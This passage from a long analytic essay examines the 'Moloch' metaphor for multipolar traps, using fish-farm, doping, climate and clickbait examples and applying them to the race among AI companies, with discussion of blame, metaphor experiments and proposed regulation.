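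A single charge would deal with both at the lake. If every farm without a filter had to pay $300 a month, a farmer who switched off the filter would lose $1 instead of gaining $299. Farmers could still care only about profit. This supports Boeree's view that capitalism is repairable, at least where someone can measure the harm and has the authority to charge for it. A charge would help less with AI, because nobody knows what to charge a company for a small chance of catastrophe.

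Schmachtenberger goes further than either of them. He compares the global economy to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up the world to do so. In his version, the paperclips are capital. The system has no central control, but it uses the intelligence of billions of people to turn their work, their ideas and the natural world into more capital.

The lake example fits this comparison poorly. A superintelligence that maximised capital would not let a thousand farms lose a combined $700,000 a month. Alexander's sweatshop owner also competes until hardly any profit is left. In a multipolar trap, competitors can lose what they are competing for, which a good optimiser would avoid. Schmachtenberger's picture works better when companies are large enough to act together, for instance to weaken a law that would cost them all money, but then they have solved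 their coordination problem in a way that harms the public.

Tegmark's two uses of the name also need to be kept separate when the subject is AI. A company with no rivals and plenty of time could still give its AI the wrong goal. A race makes that more likely, because it leaves less time to find the error. Ending the race would give researchers more time, but they would still have to work out how to give an AI the right goal.

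### Carrigan's complaint

Carrigan posted his criticism of the Tegmark interview in May 2023. He was struck that Tegmark "simply refuses to talk about capitalism" and explains competition between firms with a figure from folklore instead of political economy or even mainstream economics. He also accused Tegmark of using the name "in an actively mystical way", treating real people's destructive motives as signs of Moloch's influence. He was fairly sure that Tegmark thought of Moloch as a real force at work in society, not as an allegory.

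The first charge is wrong, because Tegmark names capitalism later in the same interview and compares it with communism. Even when he explains the pause letter on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he blames pressure from shareholders, a cause economists would recognise.

There is little reason to think that Tegmark believes in a literal demon, since he introduces Moloch as a monster from game theory. When he talks about Moloch tricking us, he describes it as an agent, but this may be a figure of speech, as when people say that the market is nervous.

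Carrigan's point about motives holds up better. Tegmark says that lobbyists captured the regulators because an optimisation has run for too long, but he leaves out which companies paid the lobbyists and what they got for their money. He is similarly generous to the executives, describing them as idealists in a horrible race and saying little about what they stand to gain from it.

Arkimedz, a listener who came across the name in Tegmark's interview, carries this habit further, writing that Moloch "enforces" the prisoner's dilemma and, in the dollar auction, "tries to force" people to think only about outbidding each other. But the police put the prisoners in separate cells, and the auctioneer made the rule that the second-highest bidder must pay too, and keeps the money. Arkimedz notices that the auctioneer always wins, yet still attributes the outcome to Moloch.

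Some traps have an auctioneer, someone who designed the game or profits from it whoever wins, and the name Moloch makes that person easy to overlook. The lake has no such person, but the AI race has at least a partial example in Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the leading developers and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia didn't design the race, and a catastrophe would hurt it as much as anyone, but short of that it does well as long as the developers keep competing.

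"Capitalism" would have drawn more attention to such companies, but it would have been a worse name for the fears of Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who worries about another country setting the standard for AI. Governments had arms races long before stock markets existed, and the communist Soviet Union took part in the most dangerous one.

### Is nobody to blame?

One reader wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Alexander's essay had changed how they saw the world, because so much of what is wrong with the world "is the fault of no one". The essay somewhat encourages this view, since Alexander writes that Moloch sets business practices and that "no one else has any choice in the matter".

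The reasoning seems to go like this:

1. The incentives reward people for doing something harmful.
2. Anyone who refuses loses out to somebody who doesn't, and the harm happens anyway.
3. So nobody who does it is to blame.

The conclusion needs another premise, which could be either that people aren't to blame for an act if refusing would have made no difference, or that they aren't to blame if refusing would have required too great a sacrifice. Both are sometimes true, but they excuse different people.

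The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case of the first kind in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job in a laboratory that makes chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to a man who would pursue the work much more enthusiastically. Williams thought it far from obvious that George should accept, because George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't for the other man's. The argument for accepting resembles the reasoning of the executive in Boeree's TED talk, who hurries because a less careful rival would otherwise win.

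The excuse fails on the lake even without Williams's argument. Steve's waste costs his neighbours $999 a month in total, whatever they do about their own filters, and it looks harmless only because each of them loses one dollar. Derek Parfit made the same point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a thousand torturers, each of whom increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Each torturer could say that no victim notices what he does, but together they leave the victims in agony.

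An AI company has a better claim that its refusal would change nothing, since in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, one company dropping out usually doesn't make the race safer. A front-runner can still use its lead to be more careful, so the claim excuses being in the race but not running it as fast as possible.

Boeree's contrast between nuclear-armed states and Instagram users is useful for comparing how much is at stake. In her Cold War example, a government with ten warheads faces a rival with 100 and really has no choice. The right-hand column is a rough judgement based on what each person would lose.

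| Who | What refusing would cost | How good the excuse is |
|---|---|---|
| A citizen in the country of electric shocks | Their life | Very good |
| A government with ten warheads facing 100 | The country's security | Good |
| The sweatshop owner | The business | Fair |
| The head of an AI company | The job, or the company's lead | Fair to poor |
| Steve, while everyone else filters | $299 a month, leaving him $700 | Poor |
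| An influencer with an established audience | Some likes | Poor, though the harm is also small |

Even the governments had more freedom than Boeree allows. The United States had over 31,000 warheads at its peak in 1967, far more than it needed to deter an attack. Fear of a stronger rival may excuse building a few hundred, but it's hard to see how it excuses building so many.

The excuse can also get stronger as more people give in. Steve could have kept his filter on and still made $700. Once 700 other farms are polluting, a farmer who keeps the filter on makes nothing, and any further polluters make that farmer lose money. The last farmer to give in does as much damage as the first, for the same gain, but deserves much less blame.

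*Moloch an illustrated primer*, a retelling inspired by Boeree's videos, shows lizards crowding round a luggage carousel. A few stand too close to the belt, the rest can't see their bags, and soon everybody is pushing. The primer answers the question "Who is to blame?" with "Moloch", but then calls the victims complicit. The second answer is better here, because a traveller who steps back behind the yellow line risks only another minute or two of waiting.

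People who can't stop on their own may still be able to support a rule that would make everyone stop. A company that really is trapped should welcome such a rule, since it removes the advantage of less careful rivals. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed it and said the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic, which had asked for changes and got some of them, wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

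Opposition to one bill doesn't prove that a company enjoys the race, since a bill can be badly written. But an executive who blames competition for the company's haste, and then repeatedly fights attempts to restrain all the competitors, can no longer use that excuse. The same is true of Mike, who can't blame competition on the lake for his actions because he refused to sign the Filter Pact.

Boeree thinks some people are to blame. She told Greenberg that people in a trap need the right amount of "guilt and responsibility", enough to make them act but not so much that they freeze. She also accepted his suggestion that a serial killer who enjoys hurting people falls outside Moloch. The name refers to harm that doesn't require malice, though people can still be responsible for much of that harm.

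### A villain with a face

Boeree likes the name Moloch because it gives people "a bad guy with a name and a face", like the final boss in a video game. Greenberg agrees that it is hard to care about an abstract problem that arises naturally, and easier to rally people against an enemy. The illustrated primer makes a similar case: once a problem has a face, people can question it and plan their escape.

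Blaming Moloch also has a diplomatic advantage. Tegmark wanted the heads of rival companies to stop together, and he could hardly have won them over by calling them villains. If Moloch threatens them all, each can admit to being in a bad situation without admitting wrongdoing.

Seeing Moloch as a villain made at least one reader feel more responsible. In *But actually, egregores* ("egregore" is an old occult term for a kind of group mind), kylescot writes that thinking of these processes as a "Big Bad" made them easier to take seriously. The blogger then took their own social media habits more seriously and looked for other systems that might be working against them, even where everyone involved meant well.

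Alexander wants his reader to picture the demon, look for it and find only incentives. But even he has trouble keeping this up over a long essay. Near the end of his section on technology, he calls competition and optimisation "blind idiotic processes" but says in the same sentence that they "fully intend" to leave humanity nothing. Later he writes that Moloch and the other rulers of the universe want us dead.

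Portraying Moloch on film can make the villain appealing, as Milton's Satan is in *Paradise Lost*. Silber's *The Many Faces of Moloch* describes Boeree playing Moloch in her beauty-filter video, with horns and red-hued eyes, stroking her face with a peacock feather among dripping candles. Silber writes that Boeree also appears without make-up or filters and looks quite nice, "But it's her Moloch one wants to ..."

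### Experiments on metaphor and blame

Some of the best-known experiments on metaphor and wording are close enough to be useful here, though they don't involve Moloch or the AI race. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people short reports about crime in an imaginary city, which in one experiment differed by a single word. When the report called crime a "beast" ravaging the city, 71 per cent of readers proposed more policing and punishment, compared with 54 per cent when it called crime a "virus". More of the "virus" readers wanted to deal with causes such as poverty.

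That would count against the hope that a monster will direct attention to the system, but the result is disputed. In 2014, Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments, adding a version of the report with no metaphor, and found no effect of the metaphor on which policies people chose. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied the next year that opinions about crime had shifted since their original study, and they found the effect again after updating their measure. If the effect is real, it seems to be small and easily lost. Moloch also differs from the beast in that it stands for a situation that may have no culprit, while crime has criminals behind it.

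The evidence on blame is similarly mixed. Caitlin Fausey and Boroditsky reported in 2010 that people blamed a woman more for a restaurant fire, and wanted her to pay roughly a third more, when they read that she knocked over a candle than when they read that the candle fell. "Moloch made them race" shifts the action away from the executives in much the same way. A well-known 2011 study of grammar and intention found that people saw a crime as more deliberate if they read that a man "was firing" a gun than if they read that he "fired" it. However, researchers repeated the experiment twelve times for a joint report in 2016 and found no such effect.

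A study of stock market commentary comes closer to Moloch because it tested the effect of describing a market as if it had a will. Michael Morris and colleagues found in 2007 that investors who read that prices had "climbed" were more likely to expect the trend to continue than those who read that prices had been swept upwards like an object. A personified AI race might therefore seem harder to stop, although the study measured expectations about share prices, not blame.

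Race language has had less attention. In 2017, Stephen Flusberg and colleagues compared a "war" against climate change with a "race" against it, and found that the war metaphor made Americans feel more urgency and more willing to change their behaviour. Their race metaphor put everybody on the same side, whereas OpenAI and Google are racing against each other.

The most relevant experiment may be the one in *The Name of the Game* (2004), in which Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had students play a prisoner's dilemma called either the Wall Street Game or the Community Game. The payoffs were identical, but about a third of the students cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two-thirds in the Community Game. The researchers had also asked dormitory advisers to pick out students who were likely to cooperate or defect, and those predictions were almost worthless.

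In 2012, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues studied why the name affected cooperation, using a Stock Market Game in place of the Wall Street Game. They too found more cooperation under the Community name, but the difference vanished when only one of the two players controlled their own move. The name apparently worked by changing what each player expected the other to do. If the name Moloch works the same way, telling executives that Moloch controls their rivals could make them more certain that those rivals will race, which in an assurance game is a reason to race too.

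## Podcasts that find Moloch behind every crisis

Alexander's essay has about fifteen examples, and each of Boeree's early films covers one subject. Podcast conversations can last two hours, and hosts and guests have used the extra time to add climate change, deforestation, political polarisation and crumbling institutions to Alexander's examples. In November 2023 Boeree said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that Moloch is "basically all of our biggest problems".

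If she is right, the AI race is part of a larger problem, and people who fear the race might do better to work on competition in general. But if only some of these problems are traps, a remedy for one may be useless for another, and nobody can settle the argument about AI by citing the Amazon.

### The Win-Win podcast

Boeree started her own podcast, *Win-Win with Liv Boeree*, in 2023. She introduces it with the slogan "Don't hate the players, change the game!" and invites listeners to help defeat Moloch. Igor Kurganov, another former poker professional, occasionally co-hosts. Schmachtenberger remains an influence, and the notes for a December 2025 episode link to his long conversation with Boeree from March 2023.

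The eight episodes from August 2025 to February 2026 give an idea of the range.

| Guest | Main subject | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle Boemeke, nuclear energy campaigner | Nuclear power | Lessons from nuclear power, the race with China |
| Emmett Shear, briefly head of OpenAI | Alignment modelled on nature | Throughout |
| Jim Rutt, former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute | Capitalism and addiction | Whether AI could be conscious |
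| Katie Lam, British MP | Britain's stagnation | How Britain could lead in AI |
| Samantha Sweetwater, writer | Indigenous wisdom | Alignment and the natural world |
| Tyler Cowen, economist | Markets and institutions | Why he thinks the fears are overdone |
| Will MacAskill, philosopher | Life after superintelligence | Throughout |
| John Schultz, Google DeepMind engineer | Language models that play poker | Throughout |

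All eight conversations eventually discuss AI, but few of their chapters are about the race to build it. The chapter on the race with China takes up about a minute of Boemeke's episode, which lasts two hours and 17 minutes. Lam and Boeree spend about five minutes on how Britain could become a leader in AI, which would mean joining the race.

Lam's episode also covers problems that have little to do with Moloch, even by Boeree's definition. One is the gangs who groomed and abused children in British towns, though Boeree had already agreed on Clearer Thinking that Moloch isn't about sadism. Another is excessive caution, such as planning rules that put protecting newts ahead of building nuclear power stations. Britain may well have too many rules, but competition doesn't force governments to pass bad ones.

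Cowen is the most useful guest for listeners who doubt the whole story. He thinks that people and institutions, rather than a shortage of intelligence, will limit how fast AI changes society, and that markets are an underrated guide to the danger. He has a point about slower kinds of disruption, which investors have good reason to anticipate. But nobody could collect on a bet against human survival, so stable share prices are weak evidence that extinction is unlikely.

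Boeree made the Schultz episode with Google DeepMind, in her channel's first paid partnership. This created a bad incentive for a podcast about bad incentives, since the money came from a company in the AI race. She disclosed this to her audience, saying that the views were her own but that there were "direct financial incentives" behind the interview.

### One generator for every crisis

On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg asked Boeree whether Moloch was a source of many of the world's biggest problems. She answered that "arguably, it's *the* source", and that she had heard people call it the "generator function" of many catastrophic risks. Schmachtenberger, who has used that phrase for years, means that one process keeps producing new dangers, so people who deal with them one at a time will never finish.

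In his account, the process is rivalry made more destructive by technology. Rivals have always had a reason to use whatever gives them an advantage, but when they fought with swords the damage stayed local. The atomic bomb was the first invention that could destroy civilisation quickly, while industry and constant economic growth can destroy it slowly by using up the planet's resources. After 1945 the great powers avoided a nuclear war, but the world they built depended on growth and long supply chains, which strained the environment and made a failure in one place more likely to spread. AI makes all of this worse, because it improves every other technology and anyone with a motive can use it.

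Schmachtenberger would be right to look for what dangerous technologies have in common if there were many of them, each carrying a small risk. Suppose ten technologies each carry a 1 per cent chance of global catastrophe per decade. The chance of getting through a century is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Making one of the ten completely safe raises that chance only to 40 per cent.

But suppose one of the ten is AI and its risk is 10 per cent per decade, while the other nine stay at 1 per cent. The chance of getting through the century is now 14 per cent. Making AI safe raises it to 40 per cent, while making one of the others safe raises it only to 16. Anyone who thinks AI is far more dangerous than everything else should therefore work on AI first and leave the general disease for later. (Both sums treat the risks as independent. Schmachtenberger doesn't, since he expects one crisis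 to set off another, as when a changing climate leads to wars over resources.)

His argument is weaker when he moves from a common pattern to a common cause. Fish farmers and nuclear powers may face similar payoffs, but cleaning up the lake doesn't remove any missiles, and each problem still has to be solved separately.

The ozone layer is a mixed case. In 1987 governments signed a treaty to limit the chemicals that were destroying it, without first ending rivalry between countries or chemical companies, and the layer is recovering. But manufacturers switched to substitutes, some of which were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to amend the treaty to cut those. Schmachtenberger could fairly call the substitutes a product of his generator, but governments dealt with them without redesigning civilisation.

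### Harris, Oppenheimer and the hunt for traces

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against technology that exploits its users. In May 2023 he and Boeree gave a talk together at Summit at Sea, a conference on a cruise ship. They proposed that misaligned incentives were the common factor in climate change, political polarisation, nuclear proliferation and the race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work about as well as people).

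A claim about misaligned incentives is easier to defend than one about multipolar traps, because it covers more cases. An arms dealer who sells to both sides has misaligned incentives, but he isn't trapped and would prefer the war to continue.

Two months later, on 21 July 2023, the image appeared in Dazed, a fashion and culture magazine. Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened that day, and Waite (2023), in *How to kill Moloch*, suggested that the physicist may have seen himself as a pawn in a larger game. Waite compared today's AI companies to Oppenheimer racing the Nazis, since each may see itself as the good side.

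The history behind the comparison doesn't fit the Moloch story well, because only one side in the race against Hitler turned out to be making a serious effort to build the bomb. In 1942 the German army gave up hope of having one in time for the war. By the end of 1944 American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project. Nearly everyone else stayed, and they tested the bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

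At first the scientists acted on a reasonable fear and poor information. Later they kept going because the project had momentum, the war with Japan continued, and some officials wanted to impress the Soviet Union. Waite's other example, the American and Soviet build-up after the war, is much closer to a trap. Using the Manhattan Project as a parable about AI requires first checking how close the rival is.

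"Once you start spotting traces of Moloch, it's hard to stop," Waite writes, and he finds more of them in newspapers, in politics and among influencers. He means this as a comment on the world, but it could also be a warning that the idea is too easy to apply.

### Four questions

A problem among people, companies or countries is a multipolar trap if the answer to all four of these questions is yes.

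1. Are there several competitors, with nobody able to decide for them all?
2. Does each gain by doing the harmful thing, whatever the others do?
3. Is each worse off once they all do it?
4. If the only choice were between a rule that stopped everyone and carrying on as they are, would nearly all of them take the rule?

The lake example passes the test. Even Mike, who refused to sign a voluntary pact, would rather earn $700 a month under the King of the Lake than nothing. Podcasts tend to skip the fourth question, which matters most for the remedy because people who benefit from a problem will reject attempts to fix it.

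| Problem | Several competitors | Private gain | Shared loss | Nearly all would take the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Yes | Often | Mostly | No |
| Clickbait | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
| A hated dictatorship | Yes | Only while others obey | All but the rulers | Yes |
| The AI race | Yes | Depends on the danger | Depends on the danger | Not yet |
| A serial killer | No | – | – | – |
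| A murderous creed | Sometimes | Sometimes | Not to believers | No |

Climate change fits well on the first three questions. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage worldwide. Imagine a hundred identical countries, each suffering 1 per cent of that damage, or $1.90. If cutting a tonne costs $50, a country that acts alone loses $48.10. If all hundred cut a tonne each, every country pays $50 and avoids $190 of damage. As Boeree says, this is the same problem as the lake.

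Real countries aren't identical, though. Countries that depend on selling oil would lose a lot from a strict rule, and so would coal companies and their workers, even in countries that would gain overall. In 2020 the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that such conflicts explain climate policy at least as well as the fear of acting alone. They found that governments adopted policies regardless of what other countries did and whether a treaty dealt with free-riders. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has also pointed out that people alive now get the benefits of burning fuel while later generations bear much of the harm. Those generations can't bargain, so even a world government might allow too much burning if it cared only about the living.

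Ignorance mattered too. For most of the nineteenth century, nobody who built a coal-fired factory knew that it would warm the planet.

Boeree's account of clickbait is popular with journalists. On The Last Invention in November 2025, Andy Mills called it "a perfect encapsulation" of what had happened to his industry in his 16 or 17 years as a reporter. Outlets chased quick attention, careful reporting became a financial risk, and the public stopped trusting any of them. Outlets do gain from clickbait. In 2023 Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed headline experiments by the website Upworthy and found that each extra negative word raised the rate of clicks by 2.3 per cent.

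But Upworthy was testing its headlines against other versions of its own. A publisher with no rivals could also profit from gloomier headlines if they made people read more news overall, and then the cause would be readers' tastes and the sale of advertising, not competition. It's also unclear who would vote for a ban. A newspaper that depends on its reputation might, but a ban would take away the only product of a site that relies on outrage.

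Boeree had more trouble with dictatorship. On Clearer Thinking, she said that a one-party state technically isn't Molochian if it turns out to be benevolent, because its end state is desirable. Under that rule, nobody can tell whether a struggle for power is Molochian until they see how it turns out. The claim that Moloch leads to bad outcomes then becomes true by definition and no longer explains anything.

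A hated dictatorship is more like Alexander's country of electric shocks. Soldiers and officials obey because they expect the others to obey, and if that expectation breaks, the government can fall quickly. On 21 December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a large crowd in Bucharest, and people began to boo. He fled by helicopter the next day. People had found out what their neighbours thought, without any prior change in the rules of the game.

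As another test case, Greenberg asked about a religion that tells its followers to kill civilians, or a political movement with extreme authoritarian beliefs. Boeree replied that ideas compete to spread, and that the ones that spread best may not be good for people, though she wasn't certain that this answered him. Her answer resembles the essay's example of the island where the rats who gave up art outbred the rest. But believers who want their victims dead don't regard the deaths as a loss, and they wouldn't accept a rule against killing. A massacre is therefore not a trap, though a feud between two hostile sects may be one if most members of both would like to end it.

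### Does the AI race pass?

Boeree says the AI race began as a "one horse race" with only Google DeepMind in it. Then OpenAI joined, followed by Anthropic and Meta, and each new entrant made it harder to spend time on safety. She leaves out why they entered. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google controlling the technology, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Both companies grew out of disagreement about who could be trusted, before they faced competitive pressure.

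On The Last Invention she added that a company that holds back a model may lose engineers, because they want to work on the latest and best products. This pressure is separate from investors and customers. It is a good example of the second question because it applies to a cautious company even if its owners are patient. It weakens as more companies slow down, because those engineers have fewer places to go.

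Whether the race passes the second and third questions depends on how likely the builders are to lose control of what they build. People's answers to the fourth depend on how likely they think that is. Cowen would see little reason for a rule that stopped everyone, while Tegmark would accept one immediately. President Trump has refused to slow down, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, so the companies may be closer to passing the fourth question than the governments are. Better evidence about the danger could change people's minds, but it would hardly change the fish farmers' minds, because they all know what the waste is doing.

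The AI researcher Timnit Gebru rejects this framing entirely. She told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that the companies were engaged in "a ploy for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour, when they should be liable under existing laws. If she is right, the companies' leaders aren't trapped, and sympathy for them is a mistake.

The details of the rules that companies ask for can help to decide between the two accounts. A licence that only a rich company can afford would support Gebru's account. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to impose would, on paper, fall hardest on the leading companies, including his own. That looks more like an attempt to escape a trap, although a leader could also hope that a general slowdown would preserve its lead.

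Boeree's claim that Moloch is "the source" is too strong. Competition makes many of these problems worse and may be the main difficulty in some. But human rivalry didn't create the parasite that causes malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year.

### The race in 2026, with and without Moloch

While Boeree's list was growing, the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter, narrowed the image to the AI race. When it interviewed her about Moloch in March 2023, they discussed beauty filters and scientific citations before AI. On 29 September 2026 the institute's podcast returned to the subject in *Visualizing Moloch*, with Tom Cozens and his short film, which the episode's title describes as about the AI race. Two weeks later the journalist Garrison Lovely discussed "the trillion-dollar AI race" on the same podcast, in an episode whose title didn't mention Moloch.

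The general version still circulates. *Who Is Moloch?* (Non-Zero-Sum James, November 2026) brings back the lizards who crowd round a luggage carousel. It jokes about the chain of retellings, from an interview with a poker player to an article she read, a poem behind the article and a god behind the poem. The most interesting part is the happy version of the scene, in which everyone waits behind the yellow line and can see the belt. Non-Zero-Sum James thinks this often happens, because people have experienced both versions and learned to act together. Travellers get hundreds of chances to learn this, but there would be no second chance after an AI race that ended in catastrophe.

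Harris has had a larger audience than any of these. He appears in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a film in which the director Daniel Roher, about to become a father, asks AI executives, researchers and critics what sort of world his child will live in. It premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026 and reached Netflix in September. In *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), the Center for Humane Technology welcomes the chance to explain "the race AI companies are in" to hundreds of millions of people, a figure that includes everyone who could watch the film, whether or not they have.

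The centre's founders had wanted something like this for years. Waite reports that in 2023 they called for a public discussion like the one that followed *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that more than 100 million Americans watched. Surveys at the time found that the film hardly changed viewers' opinions, but its effect on President Reagan may have mattered more. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", and four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to reduce nuclear arms.

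The linguist Emily Bender, who is interviewed in *The AI Doc*, dislikes the film. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) call it "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety", since those who predict disaster and those who predict paradise both assume that AI will be enormously powerful. The AI-driven hacks since the film's release make the charge of hype harder to sustain, but it is still fair to ask whether the film gives too much space to the people racing to build AI.

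Harris and Roher discussed the film on 8 October in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026). The programme's summary includes the whole race argument but no mention of Moloch. Harris says AI development has the logic of an "arms race", in which companies and countries compete for supremacy instead of building guardrails. He adds that the race changes once people are more afraid of "all of us losing" than of losing to a rival.

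That is a good short description of how a prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game, but it can mislead. In the earlier example with a 90 per cent chance of control, each player loses an expected 10 points from the shared disaster, while a player who stays out when a rival races loses only another 0.9. By Harris's standard, the fear of everyone losing already far outweighs the fear of losing to a rival, yet a player who expects the rival to race still does better by racing too.

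Fear makes it easier for racers to stop together, but when they don't trust each other, it ends the race only if each believes that by joining, they add to the danger. A film meant to change the race should therefore focus less on how frightening AI is and more on how much each additional racer adds to the risk.

None of this needs a demon, but the name helps people who already know about overfishing or arms races see that they understand part of the AI problem too. Boeree also wants it to unite people. On The Last Invention, she called Moloch "humanity's common enemy" and said that a good shared story needs one, which would let Americans and Chinese be on the same side. Harris's "arms race" does the opposite because it implies an opponent.

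Anyone who uses the name also has to explain it every time. Mills told Boeree that he kept seeing people mention Moloch on AI forums and didn't know exactly what it was. She answered with the story of the war-obsessed cult, which in this telling wanted money as well as military power. Harris can skip the explanation when he speaks to the general audience of FOX News Radio's *Extra* (2026), where the question was whether AI had become "a race to recklessness".

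Harris sometimes also blames ego, a cause that the image of Moloch tends to hide. In TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026), he attributes the race to companies, countries and billionaires' egos. An executive who wants above all to be the person who built superintelligence would hate a rule that stopped everyone, because it would keep them from being first. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that wish counts as enmity, which makes the winner less careful even without pressure from shareholders.

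## WinWin, treaties and other ways out

Boeree told Waite that when she first thought seriously about Moloch, the situation looked hopeless. Then she tried to imagine his opposite and came up with WinWin, a deity who rewards competition only as far as it benefits everyone. WinWin also rewards people for talking and working together. Boeree had the character by March 2023, when she spent about two and a half minutes on "Moloch and WinWin" in her Future of Life Institute interview. In her dark moments, she says, she asks WinWin what to do. She thinks the question also gets people to imagine good futures, which are harder to invent than bad ones.

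A farmer on Alexander's lake who asked WinWin what to do would obviously be told to leave the filter on, but that would still cost the farmer $299 a month compared with switching it off. WinWin represents a result everybody would like, but Boeree doesn't explain how to bring it about. Asking WinWin is more useful in an assurance game, where people who all ask may reach the same answer and expect each other to act on it.

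Waite argues that WinWin has mostly beaten Moloch so far, because purely selfish humans would have wiped themselves out long ago. But only survivors can make this argument, and they could make it even after many narrow escapes.

### Doping and the line between healthy and unhealthy

WinWin is supposed to know where competition stops being good for the whole. Boeree considers the Olympics healthy competition, even though the number of medals is limited, because they please a worldwide audience and bring countries together.

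Doping shows how hard the line is to draw. A medal rewards a runner for finishing first, and a doped runner may entertain the audience just as well as a clean one. Doping mainly harms the health of the athletes who do it and the rivals who stay clean. The organisers of the Enhanced Games, a contest that allows performance-enhancing drugs under medical supervision, would deny that it has to do much harm. Boeree accepts that somebody has to decide what counts as good, and told Clearer Thinking that "this is where we need moral philosophy". She still thinks most people can tell a good outcome from a bad one, which is probably true of addictive social media but less so of sport.

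If doping is bad, the same race can be healthy or unhealthy depending on how well the organisers enforce the rules. Suppose a runner values a medal at 100 points, and doping raises the chance of winning it from 10 to 20 per cent. A doper who gets caught loses the medal and serves a ban, which the runner counts as a loss of another 50 points. On average, doping leaves the runner worse off than competing clean once the chance of getting caught is above about 14 per cent. If that chance is only 1 per cent, the ban has to take away more than 980 points to deter doping, nearly ten times the value of the medal.

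Boeree's imaginary runner cheats because each rival has a 5 per cent chance of being a cheat, but doping may be more common than that. Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics, using a method that hid each person's answer even from the researchers. They estimated that about 44 per cent had doped in the past year, while drug tests at the event caught about 0.5 per cent. Another survey method at the same championships gave a much lower estimate, though it was still far above the test results.

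The Olympics have a governing body, written rules, drug-testing laboratories and bans, which is most of what Boeree thinks a healthy competition needs. But she says cheating is still "almost an inevitability" because so many people take part. AI developers compete for larger prizes with far less oversight.

### A goddess who works through competition

Alexander had already invented a hopeful deity of his own in *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015), in which two goddesses struggle over life on Earth. The Goddess of Cancer orders all creatures to "KILL CONSUME MULTIPLY CONQUER". The Goddess of Everything Else shows them flowers, oak trees and dolphins, and they long for what they see, but they tell her they can only obey the order.

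The Goddess of Everything Else shows living things that they can obey the Goddess of Cancer's command better by cooperating. Single cells join to form bodies, which spread further than the cells left behind in the swamp. Animals form packs and hives. Warring tribes grow into civilisations because the chieftains who follow the Goddess of Everything Else get richer. Each time, the Goddess of Cancer hits back with tumours, freeloaders or war. Boeree voices both goddesses in Rational Animations' animated film of the story, *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2023).

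WinWin limits competition, whereas Alexander's goddess makes cooperation a way to win it. Biologists recognise this process. In a small example of how it can work, there are two groups of 100 animals. Each animal has one offspring, plus up to two more depending on how many cooperators are in its group. Cooperators have 0.2 fewer offspring because helping others takes effort.

| | Cooperators at first | Cooperators one generation later |
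|---|---|---|
| **Group with many** | 80 of 100 (80%) | 192 of 244 (79%) |
| **Group with few** | 20 of 100 (20%) | 24 of 136 (18%) |
| **Both together** | 100 of 200 (50%) | 216 of 380 (57%) |

Cooperators become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because the group with more of them grows faster. If the groups stay separate forever, freeloaders eventually take over both. Cooperation lasts only if cooperators can periodically regroup with each other or group members punish freeloaders.

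The essay's rats live on only one island. A second island would help the artists among them only if art made a whole population more successful. The parable therefore corrects the essay more on cooperation than on art and leisure, because cooperation can make a population more successful, while art and leisure may not.

Each step also moves the fighting up a level. Cells that cooperate form animals that eat each other, and people who cooperate form countries that go to war. Humanity as a whole has no rival, so there is no selection for planets whose countries get along. Alexander solves this by having the goddess wear away people's warlike nature over many generations until none is left. Boeree would call this a change in the players, but it takes the entire history of life.

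### Four brakes on the race to the bottom

In the essay, Alexander gives four more ordinary reasons why competition hasn't already reduced everyone to bare survival. He calls coordination the one good reason and the other three bad. He then returns to each reason and asks how advancing technology will affect it.

| What slows the race | Alexander's example | What technology could do |
|---|---|---|
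| Spare resources | A dead whale sinks to the seabed, and for a while the animals that find it have more than they can eat | Minds that copy themselves could use up any surplus very quickly |
| Physical limits | A slaveholder who denies his workers food and sleep gets less work out of them | Drugs could reduce the need for sleep, and robots don't need any |
| The need to please customers and voters | A coffee grower can't sell terrible coffee, or hire pickers for almost nothing | Robots could replace the pickers, and better propaganda could win votes without better government |
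| Coordination | Students shun classmates who cheat | The internet helps people to organise, but also to trade where no authority can stop them |

Alexander compares people today to sea-floor animals feeding on a dead whale. He thinks they have enough to spare for art, philosophy and love without losing out to someone more ruthless. Companies' need to please customers looks like a more secure protection, but it depends on people having something to offer. Once a machine can do all of a person's work more cheaply, that person has no wages to spend, and companies have no reason to please them.

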